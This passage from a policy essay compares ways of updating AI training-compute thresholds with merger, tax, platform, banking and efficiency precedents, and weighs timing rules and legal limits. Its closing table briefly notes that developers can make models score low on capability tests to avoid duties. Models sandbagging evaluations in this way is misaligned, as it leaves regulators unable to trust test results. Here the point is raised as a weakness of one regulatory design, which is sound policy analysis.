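Prices rose by about 47% between 2003 and 2020, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Reforms to Merger Control* (2023), so indexing would have raised the £70 million threshold to about £103 million. Prices then rose by more than another fifth before the £100 million threshold took effect, so it was already out of date. The number of businesses above £70 million grew from 5,350 in 2000/01 to about 7,700 in 2020. Some of that growth was real rather than inflationary, so a price index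 would not have offset it.

The department also wanted a new test for purchases that the turnover test missed, such as a large company buying a small, innovative one to remove a future competitor. It proposed to cover buyers with UK turnover above £350 million and at least a third of the supply of some product or service. Adjusting the turnover threshold for inflation would not have caught those purchases. Similarly, indexing a compute threshold to past progress does not make training compute a good measure of a distilled model's abilities.

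### Income tax

The United States taxes higher slices of income, called brackets, at higher rates. The 30% bracket for a single taxpayer began at $15,000 in both January 1979 and December 1981, although prices rose by more than 37% in between, according to the Tax Policy Center's *What is the inflation adjustment for taxes in 2023?*. Suppose a worker's taxable income rose by 37% over that time, from $12,000 to $16,440. The worker now paid 30% on the last $1,440 even though the income bought no more than before, an effect called bracket creep.

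Congress passed occasional tax cuts to compensate for bracket creep, but they offset inflation only roughly, according to Tax Notes. Income tax receipts rose from 8.1% of the economy in 1960 to 9.2% in 1980. The Los Angeles Times' *Tax Indexing Is Back, but in Danger of a New Demise* says that politicians found bracket creep convenient because it raised taxes without a vote. Double-digit inflation eventually made it too unpopular. The Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981 tied the brackets and the personal exemption to consumer prices, starting in 1985.

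The tax agency now uses average prices over the 12 months to the end of August and announces the brackets in the autumn, before the tax year begins. Statisticians keep revising the price index for months, but the brackets are based on the figures available on a set date, and later revisions don't change them. A compute index could follow the same rule, which would give developers certainty, though it would be harder to justify ignoring a tenfold revision.

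In 2017 Congress changed the price index used to adjust tax brackets. The old index was calculated as if people kept buying the same mix of goods for some time. The new "chained" index allows for people buying more chicken when beef becomes expensive, so it usually rises about a quarter of a percentage point a year more slowly. Brackets therefore rise more slowly too, and people pay more tax. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation expected the change to raise about $134 billion over ten years.

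Economists had good technical reasons to prefer the new index, but adopting it still raised taxes, in a way few taxpayers would notice. A tax bracket that begins at $100,000 would, after 20 years, begin at about $163,900 if the index rose by 2.5% a year, but at about $156,100 if it rose by 2.25%.

The merger law also shows that choosing an index is a policy decision. Consumer prices have risen by about 75% since 2003, so a threshold tied to them would now be below $90 million instead of $133.9 million. Indexing to GNP keeps the threshold constant relative to the size of the economy, while a price index would keep its purchasing power constant. Wollmann notes that small deals can do a lot of harm in industries divided into many separate markets, which is an argument for the lower, price-indexed threshold.

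Congress used both indexes for the filing fees. According to the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* for 2026, the highest fee is indexed to consumer prices and has risen 9% from its 2022 level, from $2.25 million to $2.46 million. The deal size at which it applies is indexed to GNP and has risen 17% over the same period, from $5 billion to $5.869 billion.

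These differences are small compared with those in AI. Over four years, the choice between the two consumer price indexes changes a tax bracket by about 1%, while the choice between published central estimates of algorithmic progress could change a compute threshold about 2,500-fold.

### A tax threshold without an index

The alternative minimum tax (AMT) grew out of a minimum tax that Congress created in 1969 for people with high incomes who used deductions to pay very little. Taxpayers work out what they owe under both the ordinary rules and the AMT rules, then pay the higher amount. The AMT rules allow fewer deductions but exempt a certain amount of income. Congress did not index that exemption until 2013.

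By the 2000s, Congress had to act every year to keep the alternative minimum tax from reaching tens of millions of people, according to the Tax Policy Center's *The Individual Alternative Minimum Tax* (2009). It passed temporary increases in the exemption, known as patches. *Most Serious Problems Alternative Minimum Tax*, written by the official who represents taxpayers within the tax agency, describes the patches as typically last-minute or retroactive. They sometimes delayed refunds because the agency had to update its systems before it could process returns.

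For 2012, the agency set up its systems assuming that Congress would pass another patch. Congress acted on 1 January 2013, after the tax year had ended. Without that legislation, the exemption for married couples would have dropped from $74,450 to $45,000. This time Congress permanently raised the exemption and indexed it.

| Tax year | People paying | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 19,000 | Original minimum tax |
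| 2012 | 4.5 million | Exemption raised after the year ended |
| 2013 | 4.0 million | First year of indexing |
| 2017 | 5.2 million | Indexed |
| 2018 | About 200,000 | Rewritten by the 2017 tax act |

The 1970 figure is from the Tax Policy Center (2017), and the 2018 figure is from its *Number of AMT Returns* (2019).

Indexing ended the yearly emergencies but had little effect on the number of people paying the AMT. That number even grew after 2013, probably because incomes rose faster than prices. The lack of indexing had also been only part of the original problem. The Tax Policy Center points out that Congress had cut the ordinary income tax, which left more people owing the higher AMT amount. The number of payers fell sharply in 2018, after Congress rewrote the rules. An index keeps a threshold near its starting level, so indexing a poorly chosen compute threshold will preserve the mistake.

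### Populations, competitors and best products

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population. If the population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level, the Commission must reset the figure to a tenth of the new population, rounded to a whole number of millions. The population was about 447 million in 2020, so it would have to rise to about 470 million or fall to about 425 million for a reset. In 2025 it was about 450 million, and the Commission has not had to change the figure.

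No company can move the 45-million-user threshold for its rivals by growing, as it could with a threshold tied to the largest training run. The rules stop applying to a platform only after it has spent a full year below 45 million users, which keeps platforms from moving in and out whenever their numbers fluctuate.

Counting users has been more contentious than counting people. In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled supervisory fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the individual fee decisions instead of in a delegated act. An AI threshold would likewise need a legally sound method for counting operations, however good its index.

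International banking rules compare banks with one another. Regulators score the world's largest banks on their size, complexity, cross-border business, links to other financial institutions and how hard their services would be to replace. For most measures, the score is:

score = 10,000 × the bank's amount ÷ the total for all banks in the sample

Regulators then average the categories, and a bank whose average is 130 or more must hold extra capital to absorb losses. Suppose a bank has €3 trillion of the sample's €100 trillion in assets and similar exposures. It scores 300 for size, and its score stays the same if every bank doubles. If only this bank doubles, its size score rises to about 583 and the other banks' size scores fall by about 3%.

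No bank can change its rivals' scores by much, because even the largest has only a small share of the total. Training compute is much more concentrated. If the largest runs of 20 developers add up to 10^27 operations and one developer then trains a model with 10^28, every other developer's share falls by about nine-tenths. Dividing by the total would therefore do little to steady a frontier-relative threshold. Banks can, however, lower their own scores by shrinking some activities just before the end of the year, when regulators take most measurements. In 2024 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, proposed using averages over the year instead.

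Another weakness of the relative score is that all the banks could become more dangerous together without any score rising. In 2015 the US Federal Reserve added a second score that divided most of the same figures by fixed amounts from 2012 and 2013. Each bank had to meet the higher of the two scores' capital requirements. The second score worked like the absolute backstop suggested earlier for compute. Banks objected that ordinary economic growth raised this score, which resembles Sacks's objection to a fixed compute threshold.

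Since 1999, Japan's Top Runner programme has based its energy-efficiency standards on the most efficient model on sale for each type of product, such as refrigerators or cars. Officials start from that model's efficiency, allow for likely technical progress, and set a target that manufacturers usually have three to ten years to meet. Each manufacturer has to meet the target on average across its sales, so it can still sell some less efficient models.

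Officials can exclude a product from the benchmark even if it is the best one available. When they set fuel-economy targets for 2015, they left out hybrid cars, which were still a small part of the market. This kept an unusual technology from determining what every manufacturer had to achieve. An agency setting a frontier-relative threshold could similarly exclude an experimental run, but it would need rules for deciding which runs were experimental.

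According to Japanese government figures, refrigerators became about 55% more efficient between 1998 and 2004, compared with the 30% officials had expected. But in 2006 Japan had to revise its test because refrigerators used much more electricity in homes than in the laboratory. Some of the measured improvement may therefore have been better performance on the test but not in homes. An index based on AI benchmarks would have the same problem.

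Top Runner makes the rules stricter for everyone when a better product appears, whereas a larger training run raises a frontier-relative threshold and so frees other developers from their duties. Top Runner is therefore a better precedent for raising safety requirements to match the most careful developer than for deciding which developers to regulate.

### What carries over to compute

The formulas in merger review and income tax depend on conditions that compute thresholds mostly lack.

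| Condition | Merger and tax thresholds | Compute thresholds | Can a legislature create it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official measurement | Government statisticians publish it | No official figures for algorithmic progress or the largest run | Largely for the largest run, partly for algorithmic progress |
| Slow change | A few per cent in most years | Probably several-fold a year for algorithmic progress | No, but it can limit each step |
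| Independence from any one company | Yes | One model or run can move the figure | Partly |
| Agreed direction | Usually up, to offset inflation or growth | Disputed | Yes, by choosing a purpose |
| Fixed timetable | Yes | Easy to write | Yes |

The hardest problem is how fast a compute threshold would have to change. Indexing to GNP multiplied the merger threshold by 2.678 over 22 years, an average of about 4.6% a year. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a falling compute threshold would change by that factor in 11 months. Mistakes and delays would also matter more. In the 1990s the FTC was late publishing its adjusted thresholds for people serving as directors of competing companies, because of a government shutdown and a change in how the Commerce Department calculated economic output. A three-month delay makes little difference when a threshold changes by a few per cent a year,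 but it would leave a compute threshold that should fall threefold a year at about 1.3 times its correct level.

A legislature can do more about official measurement. The confidential reports and training experiments described earlier would give an agency a reasonably good figure for the largest run and a less reliable one for algorithmic progress. Even if the agency used the median of several runs, individual companies' decisions would not cancel out as they do in GNP, because there are too few companies at the frontier.

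The direction of the adjustment also affects who supports it. Taxpayers and merging companies generally benefit when an index raises their thresholds, though Congress had to overcome its own interest in the unannounced tax increases that indexing prevents. A compute threshold that falls with algorithmic progress would bring new developers under the law every year. Those developers would have a reason to oppose the index and dispute its figures, while the public would gain protection that is much harder to notice than a lower tax bill. A frontier-relative threshold would be politically easier to adopt, because it normally rises and removes duties.

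The Commerce Department had published GNP for almost 50 years before Congress first tied antitrust thresholds to it in 1990. An AI agency couldn't wait that long, but it could publish an efficiency index for two or three years before the index had any legal effect. Legislators could then see how much the agency revised its figures, and whether a single new model could change the index enough to affect who had to comply.

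## How can a threshold move without leaving developers unsure of the law?

A developer can plan around a moving threshold if it knows, before committing money to a training run, which duties the model will bring. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* makes a related point about "determination time", the stage at which someone can first measure the quantity a law depends on. Developers can prepare if they learn early that a law covers them, but if they learn only after training, the law can't sensibly require them to have trained the model differently.

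Developers commit money in stages. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers plan their computing infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training, make the final commitment in the last two weeks before it starts, and then train for 2 to 6 months. A developer that reserved chips 12 months before training could therefore wait 18 months for a finished model. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a threshold that was right at the start of that wait, and was kept fixed to give the developer certainty, would be about five times too high by the end.

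Even a fixed threshold leaves some doubt for a developer very close to it. The European Commission's guidelines accept estimates of training compute that are off by up to 30%, so a model reported at 9 × 10^25 operations might have used nearly 1.2 × 10^26. Arnold and Bernardo expect that, in most cases, differences in compute will be large enough for developers to know which side of the threshold they are on. But if an agency may lower the threshold tenfold, every developer within a factor of ten below it has reason to worry about being covered.

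### One training run under four timing rules

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations at the start of 2028. Developers whose training runs exceed it must protect the model's parameters during training, test the model for dangerous capabilities before release, and report incidents afterwards. A start-up plans a run of 9 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $16 million to $37 million by the earlier estimates. Training begins on 1 February and ends on 30 June, and the start-up intends to release the model on 1 September. On 1 March, the agency announces that the threshold will fall to 5 × 10^25 on 1 April.

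Whether the law covers the model depends on which date counts. The table's last two columns show the result if the same reduction came later.

| Threshold that counts | Reduction on 1 April | Reduction on 1 August | Reduction on 1 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of training | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| At the end of training | Covered from 30 June | Not covered | Not covered |
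| At release | Covered from 1 September | Covered from 1 September | Not covered |
| Whatever is in force (continuing coverage) | Covered from 1 April | Covered from 1 August | Covered from 1 November |

If the start of training counts, the start-up knows in February that it has no duties, while a rival that begins an identical run on 2 April has all of them. Developers would hurry to start before the threshold falls, perhaps with a small run in March that they expand later. The law could define the start as the beginning of the main pre-training run and let the old threshold expire after six months, the longest run in Erben and colleagues' range. That won't work well for developers who update a model continuously, because such training has no clear beginning or end.

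By April the start-up has used about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. If the end of training counts, it can still stop late that month, just short of the new threshold, and release a weaker model, or it can finish the run and pay for the tests. Either way it loses something it had paid for, and it can't go back and protect the parameters in February.

A release rule gives the same result here but creates a worse incentive. If the threshold is due to fall on 1 August, the start-up could bring the release forward to July and skip a month of its own safety testing to avoid the official tests. The rule also never covers a model that a company uses only internally.

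Of the four rules, only continuing coverage applies to a model that was already on the market when testers discovered that models of its size are dangerous. It also gives developers the least certainty, since no model is permanently outside the law. And if the start-up has published the model's parameters, it can't recall the copies, even under a new duty.

A legislature could apply the threshold from a different date to each duty. The threshold at the start of training would determine who must protect parameters during training, because a developer can't do that afterwards. The threshold at release would determine who must test, and incident reporting would depend on whatever threshold is in force at the time. The start-up would know in February that it might have to pay for tests by September, but it wouldn't have to rebuild its security halfway through a run. Increases in the threshold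 could take effect at once, because they only remove duties.

Existing texts give partial answers. SB 1047's cost condition, which *Legal Considerations* reproduces, used the market price of computing "at the start of training", so later price changes couldn't alter a model's status. The EU's AI Act is closer to continuing coverage with a grace period. Providers of general-purpose models already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and under the Commission's guidelines they aren't expected to retrain a model where that is impossible. But the Act has no such rule for models in training when the threshold changes, so a delegated act that lowered the threshold would need to include one.

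### What courts would protect

In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that an agency can't make a rule retroactive unless Congress has clearly allowed it. Fining the start-up for leaving its parameters unprotected in February would violate that principle. Requiring tests before a September release probably wouldn't, even though the start-up had already spent most of its money, because the release was still to come. But the agency would have to consider how far developers had relied on the old threshold. In 2020 the Court rejected the government's decision to end a programme for immigrants brought to the country as children, partly because officials hadn't considered people's reliance on it.

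EU law protects "legitimate expectations", mainly those that rest on a precise assurance from an EU institution. A company that could have foreseen a change usually can't complain about it, and Article 51(3) of the AI Act gives notice that the threshold will change. But in 1990 the Court of Justice ruled for Sofrimport, a French importer whose Chilean apples were at sea when the Commission suspended import licences, because the parent law required the Commission to take account of goods in transit and it hadn't. A threshold law could strengthen the start-up's position by including a similar clause for models in training.

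### Surprise, overreach and weak agencies

Courts would therefore protect the start-up from punishment for past conduct but not from most bad surprises. In their 2025 comments for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bernardo propose six remedies for surprise, agency overreach and weak agency capacity. Some would help the start-up much more than others.

One option is a purpose clause that limits future updates. Arnold and Bernardo's example would extend a law only to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase the risk of a particular harm. The start-up's model probably wouldn't meet the first condition, because the leading models in 2028 will use far more than 9 × 10^25 operations. It might meet the second, and the start-up can't find out until it has trained the model. The clause does stop the agency from using a law about mass casualties to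 regulate ordinary chatbots, which is the overreach Arnold and Bernardo have in mind.

They would also have the law list the data and criteria that the agency must consider. If those include published efficiency figures, the start-up can follow them and guess that a reduction is coming, but it can't work out the new threshold or the date.

Reviews on a fixed timetable would have helped more. If reductions could take effect only on 1 January, none could occur during the start-up's project, which runs from February to September. Erben and colleagues' review schedule would allow changes twice a year, so a change in July might affect the September release. To reduce the surprise, they recommend that regulators publish non-binding projections of future thresholds and avoid changes in the middle of development. They also warn that developers may time their projects around predictable reviews. Heim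 and Koessler want regulators to examine the threshold at least every couple of months, but an agency could do that and still change it only once a year.

Arnold and Bernardo's next two remedies are to choose a competent body and give it enough staff and expertise. A competent agency is less likely to lower the threshold by mistake and raise it again after the start-up has paid for tests. Having enough staff helps mainly if the agency can answer questions quickly. A developer that doesn't know whether its synthetic data counts needs a reply before its final commitment, which may be two weeks away. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 77 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2026, or about two per person, not counting the work of reviewing the threshold. Arnold and Bernardo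 also want the agency to be able to act quickly between scheduled reviews, which makes surprises more likely for the start-up.

The last remedy is notice and a chance to comment. The start-up had a month's notice, which was useless because the run had already begun. Six months' notice would have come in October 2027, before the start-up began training but perhaps after it had reserved the chips. Twelve months would have been enough for nearly any developer at the planning stage. With a chance to comment, the start-up could also have asked for an exception for runs in progress.

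### Limits on how the number moves

A legislature can also tell developers in advance how far the threshold may move. The simplest limit is a corridor, a range within which the agency may set the threshold. If the corridor runs from 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer below it knows that it is exempt, and one above it knows that it is covered. The start-up is inside the corridor and knows only that it could be covered. A threshold can also reach the edge of a narrow corridor quickly. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a threshold that starts at 10^26 and falls to match will reach the bottom of this corridor in about 13 months. A corridor with room for five years of such progress would have to extend down to about 4 × 10^23, and almost no developer of a large model would be far enough below that to be sure of exemption.

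A maximum yearly step is more useful because it depends on how long the developer's project takes. If the threshold can fall by at most half on each 1 January, then:

largest safe run = current threshold ÷ 2^(number of January changes before release)

With the threshold at 10^26, a developer is safe below 5 × 10^25 operations if its project spans one such date, and below 2.5 × 10^25 if it spans two. A developer planning 9 × 10^25 across a January would know before training that it might need to pay for tests. It could set the money aside, shrink the run or finish sooner. But the same limit leaves the threshold too high when progress is fast, as the earlier example of a falling threshold showed.

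Another design makes change the default, so that a slow or reluctant agency can't freeze the threshold. The statute lists a lower threshold for each of the next few years, and each takes effect unless the agency objects by the preceding July. Developers can treat the listed numbers as the worst case and plan around them if the agency can only postpone a reduction, but not if it can also order a larger one. Companies would probably lobby for an objection every year, so the agency should have to publish evidence for each objection.

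Since none of these limits allows for a sudden discovery, the law also needs an emergency power that expires. Suppose the agency lowers the threshold on 1 April for 180 days because testers have found that models above 5 × 10^25 operations can help make biological weapons. The emergency threshold has to apply to runs already in progress, or the next dangerous model might not be covered. The lower threshold would expire on 28 September, so under a release rule the start-up could avoid testing by delaying its release four weeks. The law should require a developer to finish the tests on any model covered during the emergency, even if the threshold goes back up. An expiry date still protects developers who haven't begun training, because the agency must use the ordinary procedure to keep the threshold lower.

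### An outdated number or a moving one?

Arnold and Bernardo call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy", because a law without it may soon stop covering the models it was written for. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes requiring regular updates to both thresholds and the rules for counting compute. An outdated threshold can also give developers less certainty than it appears to, because the longer it stays the same, the larger or more hurried the eventual correction is likely to be, as with the supercomputer controls and the alternative minimum tax.

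The argument for a fixed threshold is that developers can plan around it even if they know it is wrong. A regulator can correct some of its errors case by case, as the European Commission can by designating a dangerous model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A fixed threshold also doesn't depend on measurements that companies could influence. Erben and colleagues worry that under a flexible system, a company might disclose a new capability it has no plans to deploy, to shift the threshold against its competitors. Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress well enough to be sure that a moving threshold would be more accurate.

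Bertuzzi describes the Commission's delay over the AI Act's threshold as an early test of whether adaptability and predictability can coexist. The two conflict less when duties are light. If crossing the threshold only requires a short report, an unexpected reduction does little harm to a start-up, and an outdated threshold does little harm by making the developer of a harmless model report. If crossing it requires a licence, an unexpected reduction could ruin the start-up, while an outdated threshold could leave a dangerous model unlicensed. Heavy duties therefore justify both updating the threshold and giving developers longer notice of each change.

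The table compares the five main designs. It assumes that the scheduled threshold follows numbers written into the statute. A threshold indexed to measured progress would track efficiency better, but it would be harder to predict, easier to influence and more expensive to run. The capability-paired design uses a compute threshold to decide which models developers must test.

| Design | Predictability before training | Speed of adjustment | Resistance to manipulation | Legal exposure | Administrative cost |
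|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | High: only a new law changes the number | Low: legislators must agree and pass an amendment | High: there is no measurement to influence, though companies can lobby | Low: the legislature chose the number itself | Low: nobody has to recalculate it |
| Scheduled | High: developers can read future numbers in the statute | Medium: it moves on time but ignores unexpected progress | High: companies can't change the numbers without a new law | Low: the agency makes no new policy decision | Low: officials only publish the next number |
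| Frontier-relative | Medium: it depends on rivals' runs, but usually rises and removes duties | High for larger runs, none for better algorithms | Low: one very large or concealed run can shift it, unless the law uses a median | Medium: developers can dispute the estimate, and an EU formula would avoid repeated scrutiny | Medium: the agency must collect and check confidential compute records |
| Agency-revised | Low without long notice or limits, medium with them | Medium: about five months in the EU, 10 to 37 months in the US examples | Medium: companies can time disclosures, but officials can discount them | High: each change needs clear authority and good reasons | High: every review needs experts, evidence and consultation |
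| Capability-paired | Medium: developers know whether they must test, but not what the tests will find | High above the testing threshold, none below it | Medium: developers can make models score low, though hidden tests help | Medium: a developer can contest the result for its own model | High: someone must test each model and keep replacing old tests |
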